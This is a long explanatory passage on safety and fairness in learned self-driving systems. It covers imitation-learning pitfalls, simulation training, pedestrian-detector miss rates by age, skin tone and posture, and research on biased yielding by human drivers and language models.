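Ross and colleagues multiply the limit of εT by a factor u, the largest penalty a single wrong decision can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small, but in the worst case it is as large as T and the advantage over plain imitation disappears. A car with 2.5 metres to divide between a cyclist and a lorry can use up its margin in one bad move. The guarantee is therefore weakest where a mistake is hardest to correct, which is also where someone is most likely to get hurt.

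### Braking because the brake light is on

More data does not help if the network learns to rely on the wrong cue. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a network whose camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Someone who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later, so the light predicts braking in the recordings, and the network can achieve a low training error by braking when the light is on. When the network drives by itself, the light is off because nobody has braked, so the car continues towards a pedestrian. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls this the latching problem and explains that the hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light, while the model treats one effect as the cause of the other.

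The car with the dashboard light is a thought experiment. In their tests, de Haan and colleagues trained networks to imitate expert play in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. Some networks could also see the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. In *Pong*, the networks that saw the previous action predicted the expert's moves better on recordings held back from training, but played the game worse.

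De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's own past path predicted human driving better than one that didn't. When the networks drove, the one with the past path needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the network that predicted better clearly did not drive better.

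A network can rely on the car's own current speed to predict what speed to drive next, because a car doing 50 km/h is nearly always still doing about 50 a moment later. The prediction can be right for hours, but relying on it is dangerous for the woman at the kerb because it fails when she steps into the road and the car needs to slow down.

Open-loop tests were slow to expose the weakness. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues built AD-MLP, a small network with no camera or lidar input. It received only the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, plus a command such as "turn left". On nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings from Boston and Singapore, its trajectories matched the human ones about as closely as those of the leading camera-based planners. In 2024, Zhiqi Li and colleagues found that roughly three quarters of the nuScenes scenes involve simple, mostly straight driving. Pedestrians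 seldom affected the recorded path, so a planner that could not see them still scored well.

Newer benchmarks have largely closed this loophole, so a planner can no longer top the main ones without seeing the road. NAVSIM, released in 2024, leaves out most scenes that a car can handle by keeping its speed and direction. On its PDM score, a network given only the car's own motion and the route command gets about 66 out of 100, against 84 for TransFuser, an established model that uses cameras and lidar. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in a simulator, AD-MLP completed no routes successfully. But a blind planner's failure shows only that the test requires some vision. A planner that passes may still be braking in response to the brake lights of the car in front rather than the person crossing.

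### Rolling through stop signs

A network can also learn exactly what drivers do and still be wrong, because drivers break rules. Suppose, for illustration, that nine of ten recorded drivers roll over the line at a stop sign at 6 km/h and the tenth stops. A network that minimises squared error would learn to predict the average and cross at 5.4 km/h. One that picks the most common behaviour would cross at 6 km/h. More recordings of the same drivers wouldn't change either result. To bring the average below 1 km/h, engineers would have to count each full stop more than 45 times or discard about 98 per cent of the rolling stops.

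The best-known case of an automated car rolling through stop signs came from a deliberate design choice, not from imitating human drivers. Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta included a "rolling stop" function that let cars through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h) if they detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In early 2022, after discussions with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the function with a software update. The recall notice warned that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries from the function, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, denied that there had been any safety issue.

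The habit of not stopping completely returned as a training problem when driving systems began learning by imitation. When Musk demonstrated an early version of Tesla's end-to-end software in August 2023, he said that hardly any drivers come to a complete stop and that Tesla had to find examples of those who did, because the regulator insisted on it. Developers can therefore correct a copied habit by choosing which recordings to train on, provided they know about the habit and want to remove it.

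Musk's side has some merit, because a slow roll through an empty junction endangers almost nobody, and a car that stops dead where everyone else rolls may surprise the driver behind. But the software relies only on its detector to determine whether the junction is empty, whereas a human driver who rolls through has looked for pedestrians, or at least should have. A complete stop gives both the car and an overlooked pedestrian another second or two to react. A rolling stop saves the passengers time, but the risk falls mainly on people outside the car.

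A stop sign is also an easy case, because the law specifies what the car should do and a speed trace shows whether it did. Developers can't as easily filter out a habit such as stopping less often for black pedestrians, because no single recording reveals it.

### Filling the gaps with simulation

Developers can answer much of this criticism because they no longer train on recordings alone. In a simulator, they can make a child run into the road as often as they like, show the network the results of its own mistakes, and penalise collisions directly. Liu and Feng themselves propose training only on critical events, but they warn that these must include near misses as well as crashes, because a network also needs examples of cars escaping safely. In 2023, Feng, Liu and colleagues applied the idea to testing. They removed uneventful moments from the training data to teach simulated cars when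 to behave dangerously around the vehicle under test, which made its safety evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

Results from 2025 suggest that the approach works for training as well. Gao and colleagues rebuilt real streets as three-dimensional scenes and trained a driving network, RAD, in them with a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. In rebuilt scenes not used in training, RAD had about a third as many collisions as comparable networks trained by imitation alone. This bears directly on compounding error, because during training RAD had to continue driving from the situations its own mistakes created. But the test was only partly closed-loop, because the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

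In 2025, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving system without any human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, had copies of the system drive among one another on simulated roads for 1.6 billion kilometres. The trained driver beat earlier systems on three research benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. A driver trained this way can't have copied human habits such as rolling through stop signs. However, the simulator supplied the positions of everything around it, so it never had to find a pedestrian in a camera image. Its behaviour also depends on a reward that the researchers wrote.

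The best evidence from real roads comes from Waymo, which trains its driving model with rewards and penalties in simulation. By the company's own count, its cars had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers in 270 million miles of driving, and 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists. These figures suggest that gaps in recorded driving don't make learned systems generally dangerous to people on foot. They don't show how much of the reduction comes from simulated practice, because Waymo's cars also have lidar and a separate validation layer. They also can't be applied to a company that uses only cameras or has no such layer.

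In simulation, engineers have to decide how often a rare event happens. If children run into the road in one training scene in ten, the network may learn to drive too slowly past every school, and if they do so at the real rate, it may hardly learn from them. Liu and Feng describe the same dilemma in predicting other road users: overestimating dangerous behaviour makes a car too cautious, and underestimating it leads to unexpected failures. Engineers can generate many emergencies and then reduce the weight of each to match its real frequency, a technique called importance sampling. Liu and Feng note that its errors can grow exponentially with the number of variables in a scene, which is why most tests of this kind cover short scenes with few road users. The correction also requires knowing the real frequency, and nobody knows how often a child steps out from behind a particular kind of parked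 van.

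## Which pedestrians the detectors miss

A car can give a child extra room only if its software has detected the child. Object detectors, the networks that mark people and vehicles in camera images, find some people more reliably than others, and researchers have measured the differences by age, gender, skin tone, posture and disability. Nearly all of these measurements come from research detectors tested on single images, so they are good evidence about detection from camera images but much weaker evidence about the cars now on the road.

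### How to count the people missed

A detector draws boxes on an image and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers compare these boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. A pedestrian usually counts as found if the area the two boxes share is more than half of the total area they cover. The miss rate is the share of people present in the images whom the detector fails to find:

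miss rate = missed / (found + missed)

In a hypothetical test with 200 adults and 20 children, a detector misses 20 adults (10 per cent) and 6 children (30 per cent). Its overall miss rate is only 11.8 per cent because the images contain far fewer children than adults.

Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, apply a standard called equal opportunity to detectors. A person who is there should have the same chance of being found, whatever group they belong to. The equal opportunity difference measures how far a detector falls short of this:

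miss rate (children) − miss rate (adults) = 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points

Some researchers subtract the other way round, so a minus sign can mean opposite things in different papers.

The same gap can also be expressed as a ratio, with children missed three times as often as adults. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If a better detector misses 2 per cent of adults and 12 per cent of children, the difference halves to 10 points but the ratio doubles to six, even though children are safer. A detector that misses 30 per cent of everyone has a difference of zero, but it misses as many children as the first detector and 40 more adults. Brandão (2019) found a similar problem with real detectors in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*. The most accurate one he tested missed children almost twice as often as adults, but it still found more of the children than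 the second most accurate did.

### A firm result for age and a shaky one for skin tone

Brandão compared 33 detection methods, most of them older than deep learning, on 589 people in street photographs. About 40 of them (roughly 7 per cent) were children. Each of the 24 best methods missed children more often than adults, and the gap averaged about four percentage points across all 33. He labelled the photographs by himself, and they were not taken from cars.

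Four years later, a larger study, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), tested eight deep-learning detectors, four general-purpose and four designed for pedestrians. The 8,311 images came from four sets of street scenes taken from vehicles in Europe and the United States. Two annotators labelled people by gender and age, leaving out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden. They produced 16,070 gender labels and 20,115 age labels, and the team added 3,513 existing labels for skin tone.

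In the current version of the study, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025), the detectors miss an average of 43.89 per cent of children and 23.75 per cent of adults. The study's headline figure, a miss rate 20.14 per cent higher for children, is the difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the miss rate for children is 85 per cent higher. Every detector misses more children than adults on every dataset, and the gap is statistically significant in 30 of the 32 detector-dataset combinations. The more accurate detectors miss fewer pedestrians overall but are no fairer. Faster R-CNN, one of the two best, misses about 5 per cent of adults and 26 per cent of children.

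Only 591 of the people with age labels were children, and 68 of those were in the European night-time images. Li and colleagues randomly discarded four-fifths of the adults to check whether this imbalance had distorted the comparison, and the gap between adults and children hardly changed.

The skin-tone result has not held up as well. In the 2023 version, which the press reported widely, the miss rate was 7.52 percentage points higher for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people. The gap was 7.14 points by day and 9.68 at night. Splitting the eight detectors into two groups shows where those averages came from.

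| 2023 version, average miss rate | Light skin, day | Dark skin, day | Light skin, night | Dark skin, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX and RetinaNet | 8.5% | 35.3% | 13.8% | 58.6% |
| The other six detectors | 34.5% | 35.1% | 59.8% | 57.8% |
| All eight | 28.0% | 35.2% | 48.3% | 58.0% |

Two detectors account for nearly all of the gap. Among the other six, the difference is under one point by day, and at night they miss light-skinned people slightly more often.

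The large gap for those two detectors has also disappeared in the current version. YOLOX missed 39 per cent of dark-skinned people in the 2023 results, but in the new ones it misses 3.5 per cent of them in dry weather, compared with 4.2 per cent of light-skinned people. Averaged over all eight detectors, the skin-tone difference stays below one point at every level of image contrast, in rain and in dry weather. The miss rates for children are identical in both versions for the four pedestrian detectors but not for the four general-purpose ones, so Li and colleagues evidently recalculated the general-purpose results. In the current version, they name children and women as the groups detectors are more likely to overlook. In the 2023 figures, the detectors missed men and women equally often by day, but at night they missed 40.1 per cent of women and 36.6 per cent of men.

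This leaves an older finding about skin tone. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, reported that detectors consistently scored between 4 and 10 per cent lower on darker-skinned pedestrians, and that neither time of day nor people being partly hidden explained it. But their main test set contained only 100 darker-skinned people. By their own calculation, the margin of error for a sample of n people is

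√(ln(1/0.05) / n) = √(3.0 / 100) ≈ 0.17

or 17 points either way, which is wider than the gap itself. To confirm a five-point gap, they would have needed about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. The later study can't settle the matter either, because its skin-tone labels are the ones Wilson and colleagues had collected for their training images. A modest skin-tone gap remains possible, but the claim that detectors are far worse at seeing dark-skinned people now has little support.

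### Posture and mobility aids

Detectors also differ in how well they find people in different positions. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians filmed from vehicles in 31 European cities. The dataset marks 17 points on each body, such as knees and elbows, which a program used to work out how each person was standing. When detections needed a confidence of at least 0.25 to be accepted, the detectors missed 22.5 per cent of people on average.

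The detectors' miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or a knee bent. People seen from the side had a miss rate 6.3 points higher than people seen from behind, and 3.0 points higher than people facing the camera. Hiding an ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 4.7 points for an eye, ear or the nose.

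These weaknesses matter in driving because a pedestrian seen from the side is often crossing the car's path, one with their legs together may be waiting at the kerb, and a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs first.

Detectors miss fewer people when the software accepts boxes with lower confidence scores. ALFNet, one of the detectors, misses 61 per cent of people at a confidence threshold of 0.75 and 7 per cent when the software accepts every box. But a low threshold also accepts boxes with nobody inside, and a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there endangers the people behind it. In thick simulated fog, Pathiraja and colleagues saw false detections with confidence scores as high as 0.8, so no threshold cleanly separates real people from false detections.

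People who use mobility aids seldom appear as a separate group in driving datasets. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park, then trained and tested seven detectors on more than 28,000 labelled images. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more people and draws fewer false boxes. All seven did better on people wheeling themselves in wheelchairs (35 to 72) than on pedestrians without an aid (23 to 44). Scores were lowest for cane users (5 to 14).

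Those scores were low partly because the detectors had to name the aid as well as find the person, and they often mistook cane users for ordinary pedestrians. A car that made this mistake would still brake, but it might misjudge how long the person needs to cross. Crossing a ten-metre road takes about seven seconds at 1.4 metres per second and 14 seconds at half that speed.

The volunteers were graduate students who did not need the aids, and the camera was on a four-metre pole, so the figures don't apply directly to real wheelchair users seen from a car.

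### Why some people are harder to find

The first explanation people usually give is a shortage of examples. Wilson and colleagues counted about 3.5 lighter-skinned pedestrians for every darker-skinned one in their training images. A program trained to minimise total error can reduce it more by improving on the larger group, so it tends to detect that group better.

But detectors don't always do worse on groups with fewer training examples. Sharma, Hade and Tian, in *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, trained five detectors on 2,000 images with 942 labelled people with disabilities and 2,529 people in no vulnerable group. All five scored higher on people with disabilities, perhaps because wheelchairs and other aids have regular, distinctive shapes. Li and colleagues' check, in which they discarded adults, doesn't test this explanation because it changed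 only the test images. The detectors had already learned from whatever mix of adults and children was in their training data.

Children also take up less of the image. A 1.1-metre child 25 metres away appears as tall as a 1.8-metre adult 41 metres away. Li and colleagues found that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, which makes size a likely cause of the age gap. To find out how much of the gap it explains, they would have to compare children with adults who are equally tall in the image. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran a similar check for posture. They repeated their analysis using only people more than 110 pixels tall, and every gap kept its direction, so posture matters even for people who appear large.

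In the 2023 figures, the miss rate rises at night from 22 to 42 per cent for adults and from 44 to 68 per cent for children. Rain raises both rates by about 11 percentage points in the current version, leaving the gap between them almost unchanged. Night photographs show different streets and people from day photographs, so darkness may not explain the whole night-time increase. Pathiraja and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a driving simulator, in which they could change the fog, the darkness or the pedestrian separately. They found that skin tone and body size affected detection, but that the effect depended on the mix of people in the scene. However, simulated skin may not reflect light as real skin does.

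Labels can create or hide a gap between groups. When Wilson and colleagues tried to label skin tone in small images, even the same annotator gave different answers on different days. They therefore kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels (100 by 100, for example). This made the labels more reliable but excluded distant people, whom detectors are most likely to miss. Sharma and colleagues labelled people as elderly if they looked 50 or older to the first author. Several of their detectors scored poorly on this group, but classifying a 52-year-old as an ordinary adult is unlikely to be dangerous.

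Attempts to correct detector bias have mostly tackled the shortage of examples. Katare, Solans Noguero and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Road Users by Addressing Class Imbalance*, showed their networks rare types of road user more often, generated altered copies of the images, and made some errors count for more in training. For one network, the overlap between predicted and true boxes rose from 71.3 to 75.6 per cent, and the overall detection score from 80.6 to 83.7. They report no loss of accuracy. But the study concerns types of road user, such as cyclists and motorcyclists, and its better summary scores don't show that the method would narrow the gap between children and adults.

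The posture study shows that training can narrow one gap in detection while widening another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues gave YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector, extra training on pedestrian images. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the added miss rate for pedestrians with a hidden left ankle fell from 32.7 to 20.9 points. But the overall miss rate rose from 19.8 to 22.9 per cent, and the gap between people seen from the side and from behind more than doubled, from 3.7 to 7.9 points. At the strictest threshold the overall miss rate fell instead, so the effect depends on how the detector is used. The extra training was meant to improve pedestrian detection in general, not fairness.

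### What lidar and repeated frames change

The main objection to all these studies, which Brandão raised himself, is that a car doesn't rely on a single photograph to detect pedestrians. Its cameras capture many images of the same pedestrian as it approaches, and many automated vehicles also carry lidar or radar.

A second sensor helps most if it misses different people from those the first one misses. Suppose that a camera misses 44 per cent of children and 24 per cent of adults, roughly the averages in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, and that lidar independently misses 5 per cent of everyone. Both sensors then miss 2.2 per cent of children and 1.2 per cent of adults, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to one. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should be much less of a problem, but a child's smaller body reflects fewer laser pulses. If lidar misses 10 per cent of children and still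 5 per cent of adults, both sensors miss 4.4 per cent of children, nearly four times the rate for adults. Brandão warns that lidar data can also be biased and calls for research on it.

Repeated frames help only if the misses are not all due to the same lasting cause. If a share q of a group stays undetected throughout the approach, and the detector misses the rest at random with probability r in each frame, the share still undetected after n frames is

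q + (1 − q) · rⁿ

The table applies this to ten frames, or one second of video at ten frames a second. A lasting miss is one that persists for as long as the car is approaching.

| | Children undetected | Adults undetected | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 44% | 24% | 20 |
| Ten frames, all misses random | 0.03% | 0.00006% | 0.03 |
| Ten frames, 1 miss in 100 lasting | 0.47% | 0.24% | 0.23 |
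| Ten frames, half of misses lasting | 22% | 12% | 10 |

The gap practically disappears within a second if all misses are random, but if half are lasting, a gap of ten points remains however long the pedestrian is in view. A pedestrian's small size in the image is a temporary cause, since people look larger as the car gets closer. Other causes may last until the car is very near, such as dark clothing against a dark wall or a parked van that hides a child's legs. The true figures for a moving car probably lie between the second row and the last, but single photographs can't show where.

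Even a gap that disappears can delay the car's response. Software may require several detections before it acts, to avoid braking for pedestrians who aren't there. If it needs three detections in a row, the miss rates above imply an average wait of 10.7 frames for a child and 5.3 for an adult. The difference is half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels more than seven metres. If the three detections need not be consecutive, the difference falls to about two metres. These figures probably overstate the delay for a child close to the car, whom a detector finds more easily, but they show that a minor design choice can matter as much as the detector.

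The software can also detect someone repeatedly without identifying them correctly. Pathiraja and colleagues recount that before the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the system classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and its forecast of her path kept changing.

The most relevant evidence on deployed vehicles is still indirect. Waymo's 93 per cent reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians makes it very unlikely that its cars overlook people at anything like the rates in these studies. But the figure combines all pedestrians, and a car could be much safer than human drivers for everyone while still protecting adults better than children. Neither Waymo nor Tesla appears to have published miss rates by age, skin tone or disability. A single collision, such as the one in which a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, can't reveal a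 difference between groups. These studies apply most directly to cars that rely on cameras, though a company's own detector, trained on far more data, may do much better than the ones researchers can download.

Outsiders may not be able to count the pedestrians an end-to-end system misses, because the network does not have to output a list of the people it has found. They would have to test how the car drives, for instance by moving an adult-sized and a child-sized dummy across the road at the same speed and recording when the car starts to brake. If it braked later for the smaller dummy, the test would show a difference in protection, whatever the cause.

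## Whether learned systems treat people unequally

*Bias Behind the Wheel* found that detectors miss children more often than adults, but a car that detects everybody may still treat people differently. It may stop for one person waiting at a crossing and drive past another, or predict adults' paths more accurately than children's. Many driving systems learn from human drivers, who are known to treat pedestrians unequally.

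### The Portland crossing experiment

In autumn 2013, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins had three black men and three white men take turns crossing a busy one-way street in central Portland, Oregon (*Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, 2014). The men were all in their twenties, had similar heights and builds, and wore identical grey shirts and khaki trousers. Each made 15 crossings at a marked crosswalk without traffic lights. He stepped up to the kerb when the first cars were about 90 metres away, turned towards them, tried to make eye contact and waited until a driver clearly yielded. Observers hidden from the drivers counted the cars and timed the wait.

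| | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars that passed first | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| Average wait | 9.79 s | 7.40 s |
| Two or more cars passed first | 45.2% | 22.2% |
| First car stopped | 48.8% | 55.6% |

The results cover 88 crossings and 168 drivers. The first three differences are statistically significant, but the one for the first car is not. That difference has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way, because each group had only about 44 crossings, so it is unclear how race affects a driver with nobody ahead to copy. Goddard and colleagues suggest that later drivers may have copied those who had already driven past.

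With only three men in each group, differences between the individual men, rather than their race, could also explain part of the gap. The drivers weren't breaking the law, because Oregon requires them to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the crosswalk. The experiment therefore measured courtesy, where drivers have the most discretion. TREC's *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* describes a second field experiment led by Kahn, with women as well as men. According to NITC, the transport institute that funded the original study, researchers have since replicated that study elsewhere.

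### How a driving model could pick up the habit

An end-to-end network trained by imitation learns from camera images that show pedestrians' skin, paired with the drivers' recorded responses. If the drivers stopped less often for black pedestrians, the network can lower its training error by doing the same. It can do this without any concept of race, by linking certain pixels to a slightly higher speed. A modular planner that receives only the type, position and speed of each object can't distinguish pedestrians by skin tone, so it would copy the drivers' average behaviour towards everyone.

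The gain from copying the bias is small, though. Suppose that drivers stop for 49 per cent of black pedestrians and 56 per cent of white ones, roughly as the first cars did in Portland, and that one pedestrian in ten is black. A model that predicts whether the driver stops (1) or not (0) can use skin tone to reduce its average squared error by

0.1 × 0.9 × (0.56 − 0.49)² ≈ 0.0004

The total error is about 0.25, so the reduction is less than 0.2 per cent. Training might never pick up such a weak signal, or it might learn it from millions of recorded crossings. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a driving network does learn it.

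Other drivers' bias could also affect a self-driving car while it is on the road. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars in one week failing to stop for him at a San Francisco crossing. Waymo told him that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, and that they might not stop if the cars beside them don't (summarised in Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*). Fowler's test had nothing to do with race, but if human drivers pass black pedestrians more often, a car that follows their behaviour will too, even if its own software ignores skin tone.

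Bias can also enter through language and vision-language models, which learn from web text and images that contain stereotypes. A vision-language-action model built on one of them may carry those stereotypes into its driving. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) raises the same concern about robots, whose vision-language model may choose a different path if the request mentions a person's age or ethnicity.

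Learned systems can treat people unequally without any stereotype, simply because some people are harder to see. For *Act on What You See* (2026), researchers edited images to vary how much the same pedestrian, in the same position, stood out from the background. Their vision-language-action model, which navigates among people, made wider detours around the pedestrian when the contrast was higher. A car that did the same would leave less room for somebody in dark clothes on a dark street.

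### Asking language models whether to stop

Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, tested language models on 3,157 written traffic scenes. They took street images of a lone pedestrian about to cross, had a vision-language model describe each one, and removed any mention of gender. They then added a detail such as "female", "blind" or "wealthy", kept the rest of the scene the same, and compared how often each model decided to stop.

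| Language model | Median stop rate | Examples of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | About 70% | 61% for women, 92% with no gender given, 10% for paralysed people |
| Llama-3.1 | Almost 100% | 95% for paralysed people, at least 99.6% for every other disability label |
| Mistral | Almost 100% | 98% for women, 97% for men |
| GPT-4o | Almost 100% | About half a point lower for Muslim, Christian and Sikh people than for Jewish people |

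Qwen-3's results are alarming, while most of the differences in the other models are small. With more than 3,000 scenes per label, even a one-point difference can be statistically significant. The researchers also counted only each model's more probable answer, so a shift in probability from 51 to 49 per cent turns a "yes" into a "no". This can overstate the bias in a model's probabilities when many of its answers are borderline. The word "paralysed" also contradicts a description of someone walking into the road, so Qwen-3 may have concluded that the person couldn't cross. That would be a dangerous mistake, but a different one from giving disabled people lower priority.

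For the image tests, Yoldas and colleagues told four vision-language models to act as a driving assistant and asked, "Should the autonomous vehicle stop?" Photographs that differ only in who is crossing are hard to find, so they had each model guess the pedestrian's characteristics in a separate question and compared stop rates across those guesses. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7 per cent of people it classed as "fair white" and for none it classed as dark-skinned. SPHINX did the opposite, stopping for 20 per cent of people it classed as black and 10 per cent of those it classed as white. Qwen-3-VL stopped more often for women (35 per cent) than for men (28 per cent).

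The image results are weaker evidence of bias because a model may infer someone's ethnicity partly from the street around them, and the street may also affect its decision to stop. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) uses a cleaner method, in which researchers edit only the face in a photograph. They ask the model about income, education and whom it would approach for directions, but the method could also be applied to pedestrians.

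The image models also had the more basic fault of seldom stopping, so a car that followed their answers would endanger everybody. Yoldas and colleagues compared only scenes in which the model's own output indicated that the pedestrian meant to cross and that the car needed to stop. Even in these scenes, the median stop rate ranged from 30 per cent for Qwen-3-VL down to 1 per cent for LLaVA-NeXT.

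None of the tested models drives a car. Apart from GPT-4o, they are small general-purpose models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the researchers gave them no driving examples. The study shows that a personal detail can change such a model's yielding decision, which matters to any developer who uses one to control a vehicle. Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing personal details from scene descriptions before a model decides. Such filtering is needed because the model that wrote their descriptions mentioned gender 258 times in 3,346 scenes without being prompted to.

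There appears to be no published test of whether any deployed automated vehicle yields differently by race. The question therefore remains open in both directions. Outsiders could repeat the Portland experiment with robotaxis, without access to the software. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d between two stop rates near p, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would need about this many crossings per group:

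n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

Detecting a seven-point difference around a stop rate of 50 per cent would take about 800 crossings per group. This is far more than the 88 in Portland but feasible in a city with many robotaxis.

### Unequal forecasts and unfamiliar streets

A car may also protect some people less well because it predicts their movements less accurately. Xu and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Out-of-distribution Challenges in Connected Vehicle-Infrastructure-Pedestrian Systems for Promoting Pedestrian Safety*, tested two research models, BiTraP and SGNet, on video filmed from vehicles, mainly in Ukraine, Toronto and Tokyo. The models used half a second of a pedestrian's movement to forecast the next 1.5 seconds. In the Toronto data, the single-forecast version of BiTraP had a mean squared error 217 per cent higher for children than for adults, which means a typical error about 1.8 times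 as large. In the other two datasets, its squared error for children was 23 and 25 per cent higher. Forecasts for men and women were about equally accurate.

The result for children is based on a small sample. Children make up 0.9 per cent of the 1,835 pedestrians in the Toronto data, or about 17 people, and many of the differences between children and adults were not statistically significant. The evidence for older people is stronger in Toronto and Tokyo, but in the mainly Ukrainian data the models predicted them better than other adults. Xu and Wang also measured errors in pixels rather than in distance on the road. The same half-metre error covers more pixels when a pedestrian is closer to the camera, so some of the differences may reflect how far away people were.

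Driving models also do worse in places that weren't in their training data. PDM scores on the NAVSIM benchmark don't show this, because 89.6 per cent of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, trained planners on the standard data and again on data that kept training and test districts apart. They compared both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had been trained on. The three planners with cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower after training on the separated districts, while a planner without sensors scored 1.5 points lower. DiffusionDrive's score fell the most, and its share of scenes with a score of zero rose from 5.4 to 10.6 per cent.

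When Poh and colleagues left Pittsburgh out of the training data, two planners lost about 11 points there and less than one point in other cities. Most of the loss occurred where the standard training data included a drive past the same spot, which suggests the planners had memorised the road layout. Löwens and colleagues had found no such loss for another planner, but they used a benchmark with partly computer-generated views, where memorising a place may help less.

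Moving a system to another country can have a larger effect. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that a planner trained only in Boston had a collision rate of 0.01 per cent there and 0.10 to 0.51 per cent in three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Letting the planner adapt as it ran cut the rate in one district from 0.45 to 0.25 per cent. In *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026), extra training on three other cities reduced a planner's sideways error in Singapore from 8.64 to 5.60 metres, which is still wider than a traffic lane.

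These studies measure a system's familiarity with a place, not the income or race of its residents. Familiarity could be linked to income or race if a company records mainly in districts where it expects customers, because its system would then be trained on less data from other districts. A network that memorises places might also learn how local drivers treat pedestrians there, and so copy a racial pattern without using skin tone, but neither effect has been demonstrated.

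### When people should be treated differently

Treating everyone alike can be unfair. Children are more likely than adults to run into the road, so a car that drives past both in the same way puts the child at greater risk. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert wants pedestrians and vehicle occupants to receive the same consideration, and another wants cars to adjust their driving to protect vulnerable road users. The two demands are compatible if everyone's injury counts equally and the car drives more cautiously around people in greater danger.

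A car sometimes has to take such caution before it detects a child. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026). It was drop-off time near a primary school, with other children and a crossing guard nearby (NHTSA, 2026). A careful driver would slow down in that setting no matter who was visible.

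Giving slow walkers extra time and taking extra care near children are both justified because these people would otherwise be in more danger. Skin tone doesn't justify different treatment in this way. The black and white men in Portland stood at the same kerb in the same clothes and needed the same thing from drivers.

Xu and Wang cite research that men tend to take more risks in traffic than women, so a car that took gender into account might prevent some collisions. But if it were less careful around women, a woman who stepped into the road would be in more danger because of how other women behave. A pedestrian's speed and direction, which the car can observe directly, are a better basis for predicting their movements. Age is harder to replace with such observations, because a child standing still may run without warning.

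Group differences in behaviour may also result from discrimination. Goddard and colleagues suggest that pedestrians whom drivers repeatedly pass without stopping may start to cross in unsafe conditions. A network could then correctly learn that black pedestrians step out sooner, even though drivers had caused the difference. Slowing down earlier for them would reduce the harm, but copying the drivers would add to it. A fairness test therefore has to check who ends up safer, as well as whether the car treats groups differently.

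As with miss rates, equal stop rates aren't enough, because a car that never stops for pedestrians also has equal rates. Goddard and colleagues propose pedestrian-activated signals that make stopping mandatory, which would remove the discretion that Portland's drivers used unequally. A car could do the same without a signal by stopping for anyone waiting at a marked crossing, though some of those stops would be unnecessary.

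## What the training objective rewards

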